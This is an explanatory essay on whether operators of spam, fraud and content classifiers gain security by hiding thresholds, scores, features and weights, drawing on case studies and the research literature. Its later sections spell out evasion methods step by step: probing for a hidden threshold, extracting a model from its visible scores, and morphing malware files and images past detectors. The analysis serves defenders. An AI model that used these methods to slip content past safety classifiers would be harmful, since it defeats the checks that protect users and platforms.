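# Security through obscurity for deployed AI classifiers: what secrecy of thresholds, training data and decisions can and cannot protect

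## What a deployed classifier can keep secret

Security through obscurity is the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Computer security specialists usually use the phrase as a criticism, but the practice is routine among organisations that run classifiers, which are trained models that sort inputs into classes such as "scam" and "honest". Email providers, banks, marketplaces and social networks use classifiers to catch spam, fraud and banned content, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. These operators tend to say little about the threshold at which they block an input, the data they trained the classifier on, or why they stopped a particular message. They usually explain that an attacker, someone who wants a harmful input to get through, would use the information to evade them. The strength of that explanation depends on which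 information they withhold.

### From listing to reason

Suppose a seller on an online marketplace posts a used phone at a third of the usual price, from an account opened yesterday. The marketplace's software first turns the listing into features, which are measurable properties: the price relative to similar phones, the age of the account, certain words in the description, perhaps the number of other accounts that use the same device. The classifier combines the features into a score, a number that is higher the more the listing resembles past scams. The operator trained it to do this on old listings that staff had labelled as scam or honest. The operator also set a threshold, and acts on any listing that scores at or above it. Say the phone scores 2.3 and the threshold is 2. The operator's decision may be to block the listing, send it to a human reviewer, or leave it up but push it so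 far down the search results that few buyers see it. The operator may then give the seller a reason for the decision, or give none.

The operator can hide something at every step, but less at each later one. The seller wrote the description and knows how old the account is, but cannot see which properties the software measures. The operator can also refuse all access to the model and its training data. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, lists that refusal among the field's "security-by-obscurity" defences, along with collecting training data at varied times and places, using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, and adding randomness to the output so that attackers get imperfect feedback. The score and the threshold can stay on the operator's servers. If the operator blocks the listing, the seller can see that it has gone.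 The operator can keep the decision secret only by demoting the listing without telling the seller, and a suspicious seller may still notice by searching for the phone.

### An invented marketplace

The running example is a hypothetical marketplace that screens 100,000 listings a day, of which 1,000 (1%) are scams. The scores of honest listings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of scams follow the same curve centred on 3, or N(3,1). Because the two curves overlap, no threshold can separate all the scams from all the honest listings.

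With the threshold at 2, the operator blocks 84.1% of scams, or 841 a day, and lets 159 through. It also blocks 2.28% of the 99,000 honest listings, about 2,250 a day. These are false positives, honest inputs that the operator treats as harmful. Nearly three in four of the listings it blocks are honest, because honest listings outnumber scams 99 to 1.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other.

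| Threshold | Scams blocked per day | Scams let through | Honest listings blocked | Share of blocked listings that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 977 | 23 | 15,710 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 933 | 67 | 6,610 | 12% |
| 2 | 841 | 159 | 2,250 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 691 | 309 | 615 | 53% |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 134 | 79% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 stops another 92 scams but also blocks about 4,360 additional honest listings, or about 47 for each extra scam stopped. No threshold removes both kinds of error. The operator would need a better classifier that separates the two curves further to do that.

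At a score of *s*, the scam curve is exp(3*s* − 4.5) times as high as the honest curve, or about 11 times as high at the phone's score of 2.3. But there are 99 honest listings for every scam, so the odds that the phone is a scam are 11 to 99, or one chance in ten. At the threshold of 2, the odds are about 4.5 to 99, so an operator that chose this threshold on purpose is willing to block about 22 honest listings to stop one more scam at that score. This is a judgement about whose losses matter, and an operator might prefer to keep it secret for reasons unrelated to attackers.

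### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the key

The standard objection to this secrecy dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second rule held that a cipher should not require secrecy and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system."

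The secret is the key, a short string of numbers or letters that sender and receiver share. It is more practical to hide the key than the design, because thousands of people build, carry and operate a cipher machine. One of them may talk or take a bribe, and sooner or later the enemy captures a machine. An army that relied on a secret design then has to invent, test and distribute a new one, while an army that relied on a key can issue a new key the same day. An enemy who has the whole design still has to find the right key, and the designer can make the number of possible keys as large as he likes.

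Kerckhoffs's principle limits what a designer may rely on for security, but it does not require anyone to publish the design. Governments often keep the ciphers for their classified material secret as an extra layer of protection. Modern cryptographers are stricter than Kerckhoffs in one respect. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) points out that they tacitly assume that if a method of breaking the system exists, the attacker will find it.

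Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have adopted the principle. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies a classic list of rules for secure computer systems, including "open design", to learned models. It judges the gains from a secret design to be quite limited, since an insider can leak a model and anyone holding a device that runs it can reverse-engineer the software. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, tells researchers to assume that the adversary knows the inner workings of the defence. It allows a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

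### Where the comparison strains

A deployed classifier meets those conditions poorly. Replacing a leaked model means retraining it, and the replacement will probably resemble the original, because the operator has much the same data to train on. Replacing a threshold takes a minute, but every block or pass shows the sender which side of it an input fell on. Most classifiers have nothing else that could serve as a key. Some researchers have tried to add one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with a secret keyed block inside it, and assumes the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can observe the outputs. It does not address an attacker who also has the key. An operator can also vary its threshold in a way that only someone with a key could predict, but this is uncommon.

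A deeper difference is that a good cipher remains secure even when the attacker knows everything except the key. Reading the messages without the key would take more computation than anyone has, and cryptographers can say fairly exactly which mathematical problem that claim depends on. Nobody has a comparable argument for a scam classifier. The marketplace's operator knows that roughly 159 scams a day get through even when all its secrets are kept, because some sellers who don't know the threshold write listings that happen to score below 2.

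Secrecy doesn't correct these errors or prevent the 2,250 honest listings from being blocked each day. It can make it harder for a scammer to cause such an error on purpose and to keep causing it. This protection is useful but much weaker than a key's, because a wrong guess at a key teaches the scammer almost nothing, whereas a scammer succeeds as soon as a listing passes.

Read strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle is a standard that present classifiers fail whether or not their operators publish anything. Operators need not publish everything as a result, but the principle is still useful to them. An operator that cannot say how its classifier would perform against a full-knowledge attacker, one who has the model, its features, its training data and its threshold, does not know how much of its protection comes from the classifier and how much from the attacker's ignorance.

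### The case against relying on secrecy

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from the security field's long argument over secrecy. They first concede that it is "in a technical sense correct" to say that hiding a design helps protect it. They reason that if an engineer takes every good security measure and also declines to describe the system, an attacker has to work out how it functions before looking for holes in it.

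Hall and colleagues object that an organisation relying on secrecy as its main protection is taking a risk and may feel safer than it is. They also argue that secrecy indirectly weakens the system over time, chiefly because it keeps out people who would have found its faults. To find such faults in security systems, companies pay outsiders to report them, and the US standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through public competitions in which every entrant must describe its design in full. In the longer version of the paper, Hall and colleagues add that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack that someone publishes, so an operator that suppresses the publication still has the flaw.

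For years, organisations removed the names from sensitive records and released the rest as safe. Researchers then identified people in data published by AOL and Netflix, and these demonstrations did more than earlier warnings to persuade organisations to take the risk of re-identification seriously. Similar scrutiny is harder to carry out on AI systems. The terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the necessary testing, and Hall and colleagues report that developers have told some researchers to cut parts of their findings.

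They defend graded disclosure rather than total openness. The finder of a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes after a delay that leaves time for a repair. Their evidence is the experience of the security field, much of which, they say, survives as folklore with few written records. They do not measure what secrecy does for any deployed classifier. They also repeat a caveat from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix what those people find.

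### The operators' case

Operators reply that abusers can exploit a disclosure at once, while a repair takes time. For example, a US court found that Google had illegally monopolised online search and ordered it to share data with certain competitors, including a spam score for each page in its index. In an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, objected that the scores might leak from those competitors. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," she wrote, because a spam-fighting signal loses its value once outsiders know it. She noted that spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and fill them with spam, and that the scores could show them which sites Google already trusts.

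According to Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*, spammers began paying each other for links after the company's founders published a paper in 1999 on PageRank, their method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. Google puts the current volume at 40 billion spammy pages a day, so even a small rise in spammers' success rate would affect a great many people.

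The marketplace example shows why the delay is harmful. Suppose the operator publishes its list of features, and scammers adjust their listings until their average score drops from 3 to 2. At the old threshold, the operator now stops 500 scams a day instead of 841. It can get back to 841 that same evening by lowering the threshold to 1, but it will then block about 15,700 honest listings a day, up from 2,250. The better remedy is to find new features and retrain on the new scams, but the operator must first wait for enough of those scams to succeed and for someone to report and label them. Until then, it must either let more scams through or block more honest listings.

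A software developer can usually fix a bug by shipping a patch, which is why delaying publication of the flaw until then works so well. A classifier's operator may have no patch to ship, only new features that will also become less effective. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI has more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because in both AI and biosecurity people find flaws that they cannot readily fix. They also concede to operators that publishing a system's details could by itself make the system less useful. When people know that a measure decides something they care about, they try to influence it, and it stops tracking what it was meant to track. They say this problem has no good analogue in security.

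Reid's claim that outside knowledge eliminates a signal's value seems right for some features and doubtful for others. A scammer who learns that the marketplace distrusts new accounts can open one and wait a month. Learning that it distrusts requests for payment outside the site is less useful, because the scam may depend on them. Her claim covers both kinds of feature and goes further than her own example, which concerns a leaked table of scores for particular pages. It is also a sworn statement by one side in a lawsuit, and the same affidavit objects to helping Google's competitors. No court has settled the matter. The judge refused for now to pause his order, saying nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference for the harms", according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority'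 For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department have asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as December 9, 2026.

Both sides can point to real cases because the cases differ. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argues that disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, and that the balance depends on the setting. Publishing a military base's defences would help the enemy and hardly anyone else, whereas many outsiders can repair flaws they learn about in widely used open-source software. The marketplace has features of both. Outsiders cannot patch its classifier, so disclosure improves the defence only if the operator acts on their reports, which favours secrecy. But Swire also found that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well against attackers who can easily keep trying, as scammers can by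 posting new listings.

How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on the defence. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The first trespasser to fall into the pit reveals it to everyone behind him, whereas a burglar can walk past the camera many times without learning where it is. Blocking a listing is like the pit, because it shows the scammer that the listing was caught. Leaving the listing up but quietly hiding it from buyers is closer to the camera, at least until the scammer becomes suspicious that no buyers have responded.

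## Listing the secrets, who they should stop and how they get out

Whether secrecy works more like the pit or the camera depends on what the operator hides. An operator that refuses to discuss its classifier is usually hiding eight things, which differ in how many people already know them and how fast the operator could change them after a leak. The inventory below is a rough one for the marketplace, and its replacement times are estimates.

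| Secret | Who already knows it | How an outsider could learn it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Staff who tune the classifier | Post listings of varying suspiciousness and see which ones vanish | Minutes, but moving it changes both kinds of error |
| Score | The operator, plus any partner or app that receives it | Read it wherever the system displays or transmits it | No separate replacement; it changes when the model does |
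| Features | Engineers; sellers know their own details but not which ones count | Internal documents, a former employee, guesswork, comparing many cases | Weeks to months, if good alternatives exist |
| Model weights (the numbers the classifier learned in training) | A few engineers, and potentially anyone who owns a device that runs the model | Theft, extraction from a device, imitation of its answers | Days to weeks, with a result much like the original |
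| Training data | Staff and contractors who label it; each seller knows their own listings | Theft, or collecting similar listings from the public site | Months or years, because new data has to accumulate |
| List of known bad items | The operator and any organisation that supplies or shares the list | A leak, or uploading an item to see whether it passes | Hours for the format; the items themselves stay the same |
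| Decision | The seller, if the operator blocks; perhaps only staff, if it demotes | Search for the listing from another account | Minutes for future cases; people remember past ones |
| Reason | The reviewer, and the seller if anyone tells them | Ask, appeal, or compare notes with other sellers | No replacement; a seller who has heard it keeps it |

These secrets depend on each other. Someone who has the weights and the software that computes the features can score any listing on their own computer, so hiding the score from them is pointless. They can also find the threshold by posting a handful of listings whose scores they already know. Knowing that the threshold is 2, however, is of little use to someone who cannot compute a score.

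### Five kinds of people

Strategic users want a favourable decision and may well deserve it. For example, an honest seller might raise the price of a phone after hearing that cheap phones look suspicious. These users spend little and get only one or two tries, since few people can apply for the same loan every day. Secrecy about features and reasons hinders them most, but they still try. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) argue in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that people facing a secret rule piece together an approximate one from friends, media advice and other people's results, and act on it. Their example is a loan applicant who holds several credit cards to look better to the bank, even though holding them has nothing to do with whether the applicant will repay.

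Casual abusers want quick money or amusement, spend almost nothing and leave after a few failures. On the marketplace's figures, an ordinary scam has a 16% chance of getting through, and someone who posts three different ones has about a 40% chance that at least one does. Hiding almost any row of the table keeps casual abusers at those odds, because they won't work to learn what it contains. They can improve those odds if someone who has done that work sells them the result as a guide or a tool.

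Professionals do this for a living with many accounts and expect some of their listings to be blocked. If a professional posts twenty different scams, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets through by luck. (This assumes that the scores are independent. Twenty near-copies of one listing would tend to pass or fail together.) The number of accounts can be very large. X, formerly Twitter, said it had removed 200,000 automated accounts linked to China, according to Infobae's *X de Elon Musk lanza función para avisar a usuarios* (2026). Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, examined 90 of the accounts' messages and found that each account behind them had posted only two or three times before it was suspended. He concluded that the messages had probably reached no real people. But if the other accounts were similar, the network made several hundred thousand attempts in total.

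A secret threshold only briefly slows an attacker with that many tries. Hiding decisions and scores hinders professionals more, because they can't tell which accounts still work or how close each attempt came to succeeding. Secret features help until professionals work them out by comparing cases. After that, only those that are hard to fake still help.

Some groups, including criminal businesses, government agencies and university laboratories, can train their own models and want either to evade a classifier reliably or to publish that they could. They need skilled people more than money. They may need few tries against the operator because they can practise on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real one, as outsiders did in 2019 with an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. Hiding the weights therefore hinders them less than it might seem to. They are still hindered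 by anything they cannot reproduce, such as training labels from private complaints, a feature that only the operator can observe, or an unpublished list of known bad items. Hiding the classifier's decisions also hinders them, because they cannot then easily check the surrogate's predictions.

Insiders don't need to probe the classifier to learn its secrets. An employee, contractor or business partner may disclose a secret for money, from a grievance, on principle or by mistake. Keeping a secret in the table doesn't hinder an insider who already has access to it, so protection depends on giving fewer people access and being able to replace what they know. Insiders rarely have access to every secret, though. A contractor who labels listings sees the training data but has no reason to see the weights.

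### Secrets on other people's devices

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. A model called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a hash, a short string that should stay the same when someone resizes the picture, and the system would look for a match on the list.

The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) reported that the model appeared to have been on devices since the release of iOS 14.3 on 14 December 2020. It stayed out of the news for eight months, until the developer Asuhariet Yvgar published a reconstruction about two weeks after Apple's announcement. Another user soon found a collision, two different images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is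 Not the Version* (2021). The eight months are therefore weak evidence of how hard the model was to extract, and the two weeks are a better guide to how long such a secret lasts once people have a reason to look.

Apple answered that the extracted model was not the final version. Scanning had not begun, so the extraction let no illegal images through. But it let outsiders test the model, and *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) concluded that NeuralHash was not robust to deliberate changes to an image. The paper treated the list differently from the model, recommending that operators restrict public access to the list because a leak would make it easier to produce false matches in large numbers. It also recommended that an independent body inspect the list for manipulation and non-criminal material.

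The security blog Educated Guesswork saw secrecy as the main defence Apple might have against evasion, but pointed out that seriously concealing the model would undercut Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the system. Apple was asking people to accept a scanner on their own phones, so it had an unusually strong reason to let them inspect it.

Antivirus software also runs on customers' machines. On 18 July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber claimed in a published report that it could bypass the antivirus product of Cylance, a BlackBerry company, which uses machine learning to score files. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) criticised Skylight for giving Cylance no warning. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed a problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances.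 By 21 July the company had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it promised an update for customers' machines within days.

The company responded quickly, but its fix was only partial. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, expected no easy solution because the flaw belonged to a broader class of weaknesses in machine learning. The company had added protection against tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC judged that these changes should stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find. Skylight's work showed that evasion was possible but gave no evidence that criminals had used it. No one can say with confidence when the exposure began, because every customer had a copy to study and a criminal who found the weakness would have kept quiet.

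### A leak and a pool of credit reports

Details of Google's search features became public through a leak, without anyone having to reverse-engineer the search engine. MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* reports that an automated bot released internal documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the marketing company SparkToro, received a tip about the documents on 5 May 2024, and by the end of that month Google had confirmed that they were authentic.

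The leak covered more than 2,500 pages of documentation and over 14,000 attributes, which are properties that Google might use in ranking. ProMarket compared them to the ingredients of a dish without the recipe, because the documents gave no weights. Google said some of the information might be outdated or incomplete. Some of the attributes may have been secret since the company's early years and others for only months, so there is no single figure for how long they stayed secret. Google declined to discuss the details, saying that confirming or denying them could help spammers. Like Reid in a later affidavit, Google predicted harm but did not measure it.

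In Germany, members of the public pooled their own results. SCHUFA, the country's leading credit bureau, had used a secret score since 1997. In February 2018 two non-profit groups, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, asked people to use their legal right to see their own data and donate the reports to a project called OpenSCHUFA. People sent SCHUFA more than 8,000 requests in the first week (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2018). According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, more than 3,000 people eventually donated reports, and journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of them.

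The formula had been secret for 21 years, and the journalists learned a good deal about the scores without obtaining it. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that women, older people and those who moved house less often tended to get higher scores. The journalists also identified four versions of the score, and some people did worse under a newer version for no apparent reason. The Open Knowledge Foundation objected that SCHUFA still supplied old versions, so a person's credit standing could depend on which version their bank requested. The donors were volunteers, so the sample is a poor guide to the population, but it was enough to expose the multiple versions, a fault that affected honest people.

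The findings did not show that borrowers had begun to game the score. SCHUFA has since moved towards disclosure. Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* describes the planned replacement as simpler and more transparent. According to *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*, from the news aggregator Particle, the new score will use 12 criteria and range from 100 to 999, and a portal will show customers which entries affect their result. A lender that relies on the score faces mostly strategic users with few tries, so SCHUFA's case is weak evidence about what a spam filter could safely publish.

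### What X chose to publish

Twitter, now X, first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The code left out most of what determined a ranking, because models had learned that from users' past behaviour and, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted, the company could not release the models or the data. X then left the published code out of date until a new release in January 2026, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Newer code does not necessarily reveal more. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann observed that earlier code directly showed a preference for posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, but that the newer system selects posts with a trained model, where such a preference would be harder to see.

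The release of 13 August 2026 went much further, and included the working code for ranking and filtering posts and the coefficients X uses to rank them. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists a coefficient of 0.5 for a like, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report of abuse. The system multiplies each coefficient by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and reports are on average over a thousand times rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005. Readers who compared only the coefficients quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day.

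Publishing the −234 coefficient raises the fear that groups will report posts they dislike in order to bury them. X says such reporting has limited effect because the ranking counts a report only when the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed, and the report mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. If the code works as X describes, knowing the coefficient would help such groups little.

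X published its ranking algorithm but kept secret the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X said bad actors could use the information to evade those rules or create spam. The release is therefore better evidence about publishing a ranking formula than about publishing an abuse classifier.

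X also disclosed some decisions it had previously made quietly. Antipov explains that a post with a spam label can remain visible to the author's followers while X stops recommending it to strangers. A new tool, Under the Hood, lets some users see the labels on their accounts and posts over the previous month. They need an account at least a year old and about ten posts in that month. Whatever X's motive, these conditions make the tool less convenient for a professional with a supply of new accounts. Infobae reported that X extended the tool in September to show when a legal demand had led X to withhold a post in a particular country.

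It is too early to know whether the August release helped spammers, and X holds most of the data that could answer the question. The release is already dated, because in early October Musk announced new models for finding and ranking posts, and X did not disclose how much influence they have, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

### The cases nobody reports

These cases don't show that classifier secrets usually get out, because secrets that hold don't make the news. If 1,000 operators hid their thresholds and five of those thresholds became public, someone reading the case reports would see five secrets and five failures, even though the failure rate might be only 0.5%.

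The failure rate may also be far higher. If scammers have privately worked out another 200 of those thresholds, it is 20.5%, and the reports look the same. Researchers and campaigners aim to publish what they find, but a scammer who finds something useful has good reason to hide it from the operator and rival scammers.

The holding times have the same defect. Eight months for NeuralHash and 21 years for SCHUFA come only from secrets that someone publicly broke, at least in part, and they measure the time until the public found out. An attacker may have broken those secrets earlier, and secrets that have never made the news may still be holding. An operator therefore cannot cite the absence of known leaks as proof that its secret has held, and a list of famous leaks is not enough for a critic to estimate how likely the next secret is to fail.

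## Hiding the threshold and the score

The known leaks are poor evidence of how long a threshold stays secret, but an operator can estimate how much a scammer would have to spend to find it. In the marketplace example, a few dollars would be enough, unless something besides secrecy makes guessing slow or expensive.

### Seven probes

Suppose a scammer knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 3, can adjust a listing to any score in that range, and sees at once whether the marketplace blocks it. The scammer first posts a listing that scores 2 as a probe, an input sent to learn how the classifier responds. If the marketplace blocks it, the threshold is 2 or lower, and the next probe scores 1.5. If the listing passes, the threshold is higher, and the next probe scores 2.5. Each probe halves the remaining range, so seven probes shrink its width from 2 to 1/64.

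If a scammer loses an account each time a listing is blocked, and a new account costs $5, the search uses up 3.5 accounts and costs $17.50 on average, because the marketplace blocks half the probes when averaged over all possible thresholds. If the threshold is exactly 2, the marketplace blocks only the first probe and the search costs $5. A scammer who posts ordinary scams without searching for the threshold loses about 5.3 accounts, or $26, for each scam that gets through. That is more than the average cost of the search, whose result the scammer can use for every later listing until the operator moves the threshold.

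The scammer could also skip the search and keep every listing's score just below 1, which passes wherever the threshold is. Because the threshold is secret, that scammer gives up the range between 1 and 2, where the price can be lower and the offer more tempting.

When only blocked probes cost money, some methods are cheaper than halving. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, a scammer can start at a score of 1 and raise it by 1/64 until the marketplace blocks a listing. This loses only one account but takes many more probes than halving. With two eggs, or two accounts to lose, the scammer can take large steps first and small ones afterwards.

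If the marketplace announces its decisions a day late, the halving search takes a week. A scammer in a hurry can instead post 127 listings at once from 127 accounts, one for each possible step, and lose about half of them.

| Search | Most probes needed | Accounts lost on average | Cost | Longest time if decisions take a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 7 | 3.5 | $17.50 | 7 days |
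| Step up from 1 by 1/64 | 127 | 1 | $5 | 127 days |
| Step up by 1/8, then by 1/64 | 22 | 1.8 | $9 | 22 days |
| Post 15 at once, then 7 at once | 22 | 11 | $55 | 2 days |
| Post 127 at once | 127 | 63.5 | $318 | 1 day |

In practice, even probes that pass usually take time and use up some of an account's daily allowance. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives a search rule that accounts for both kinds of probe. If a blocked probe counts *c* times as much as one that passes, the attacker tests the point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way up the remaining range. This is halving when *c* is 1, and it approaches stepping up from the bottom as *c* grows. When *c* was 1,000, the weighted total of probes was about 2.5 times as high with halving as with this rule.

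### Which assumptions protect the threshold

The width of the range hardly matters. If the scammer had to search from 0 to 4, they would need only one more probe, at an average cost of $2.50.

The price of an account matters much more. If every seller had to verify an identity that costs $200 to fake, halving would cost $700. Stepping up from the bottom would still cost only $200, so an operator that penalises only blocked listings leaves attackers a cheaper option. It can remove that option by charging for allowed listings too, for example with a posting fee, though honest sellers would also have to pay it.

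A day's delay protects the threshold only from scammers who can't wait, since a patient one still pays $17.50. The calculation also assumes that the threshold is fixed and the same for every account, and that the marketplace doesn't notice that the accounts are linked. Operators can undermine these assumptions by randomising thresholds and limiting probing.

The assumption that most affects how much protection secrecy gives is that the scammer can set a listing's score exactly. An operator that hides the threshold usually hides the score too, which makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. The scammer can start with a phone at a third of the usual price, which the marketplace blocks, and the same phone at full price, which it allows, then keep testing the price halfway between the highest blocked price and the lowest allowed one. Seven probes find the lowest price that passes to within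 about half a percent of the usual price. That result holds only for similar phones from similar accounts, and the scammer still doesn't know whether an older account could have listed the phone for much less.

### What a visible score adds

A scammer who can see scores can get that information with little effort. Suppose the marketplace uses only two features, the discount and whether the account is new, and each adds to the score in a fixed proportion. A full-price phone from an old account scores −1. The same phone at half price scores 0.5, so a 50% discount adds 1.5. A full-price phone from a new account scores 0.3, so being new adds 1.3.

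The scammer can now calculate the score of a listing that nobody has posted. The phone at a third of the usual price from a new account scores −1 + 2 + 1.3, or 2.3. Raising the price to 44% of the usual one lowers the score to 1.98, and using an old account instead lowers it to 1. The marketplace allowed all three probes, so the scammer learned this without losing an account.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same arithmetic on logistic regression, a common classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant. The attacker can undo the conversion, so each visible probability gives one linear equation, and the attacker can solve for all the unknowns with *d* + 1 suitably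 chosen probes. For the models in the experiments, this took 41 probes on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input.

When Tramèr and colleagues used decisions alone, an exact method needed about 2,050 probes on average, 50 times as many as with scores. Another method, which repeatedly trained a copy and probed the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, needed 827 probes to match the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. If a marketplace blocked half of those 827 probes, the scammer would lose about $2,070 in accounts. Hiding the score would then protect the operator far more than hiding the threshold, but still not much against a professional. The experiments are ten years old and used small models, and the attackers could submit any feature values they liked. A scammer can't easily get an account of a chosen age on demand, so the real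 cost would probably be higher.

### How the number of probes grows

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) introduced the exact method. It assumes a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses, has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows, and wants the smallest change that gets the blocked input through.

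The attacker starts with one blocked input and one allowed input, and changes the blocked one to match the allowed one, a feature at a time, until the decision flips. This takes at most one probe per feature and finds an input near the decision boundary. The attacker then moves the input almost onto the boundary by repeatedly halving the range in which the decision flips. Next, the attacker measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the decision again, which reveals the features' relative weights. The attacker can then change only the feature that lowers the score most for the effort of changing it.

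The number of probes grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and doubling the precision adds only about one probe per feature, so a classifier with 40 features needs only hundreds of probes. Yes-or-no features are harder because the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even working out whether such a feature can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But if no change is worse for the attacker than another, the attacker can still quickly find an input that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

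*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson et al., 2010) extended this to classifiers with curved boundaries, as long as either the blocked inputs or the allowed ones form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Mapping the boundary is generally hard, so the method searches directly for an input that passes and is close to the one the attacker wants to send. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the number of probes is polynomial in the number of features and the level of approximation. It therefore doesn't grow exponentially, but it can still be too large for an attacker who loses something with each failed probe.

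### Evasion when only decisions are visible

Modern classifiers often have boundaries far more complicated than these proofs cover, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. An earlier group had evaded detectors of malicious PDF files by using their scores, and suggested that hiding the scores would stop the attack. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) tested that suggestion in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*.

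The attacker has a program that makes random edits to a malicious file, and an isolated computer (a sandbox) that shows whether the file still does harm. The attacker keeps editing the file and counts how many edits it takes before the detector accepts it, and how many before it stops doing harm. If the detector accepts the file while it is still harmful, the attacker has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker picks the series of edits in which the two counts were closest and starts again from a point along it. The counts stand in for the hidden score because they show which blocked file is nearer to getting through.

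This worked on all 500 test files against two detectors, PDFRATE and Hidost. Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and allowed at most 2,500 probes per file. Lowering PDFRATE's threshold from its default of 0.5 to 0.35 cut the success rate to 35%. The earlier method, which had access to the scores, succeeded 26% of the time. Hiding the scores therefore didn't stop the attack, and moving the threshold did more to limit it. Scores may still be useful to an attacker, since the newer method also made better use of the sandbox. PDFRATE could use the stricter setting because its developers had found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference to accuracy, whereas a stricter threshold would make the marketplace block thousands more honest listings.

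Most of these searches took hundreds of probes, and the researchers ran the detectors on their own machines, where a flagged probe had no consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged probes separately in an attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. A standard method needed 225 probes for a typical image, and the detector flagged 172 of them. A version that approached the boundary from the allowed side needed 311 probes, but the detector flagged only 79. The changes were noticeable but didn't disguise what the images showed.

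The commercial service did not punish flagged images, so the cost to a real abuser is an estimate. Meta's published policy restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under that policy, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the careful attack would need 12 accounts and the standard one 25, which at $5 per account comes to $60 and $125. If the platform closed an account after every flagged image, the cost for a single picture would rise to $395 and $860, far more than the $17.50 for the marketplace's threshold. An attacker has thousands of pixels to adjust in an image and no single variable that moves the score.

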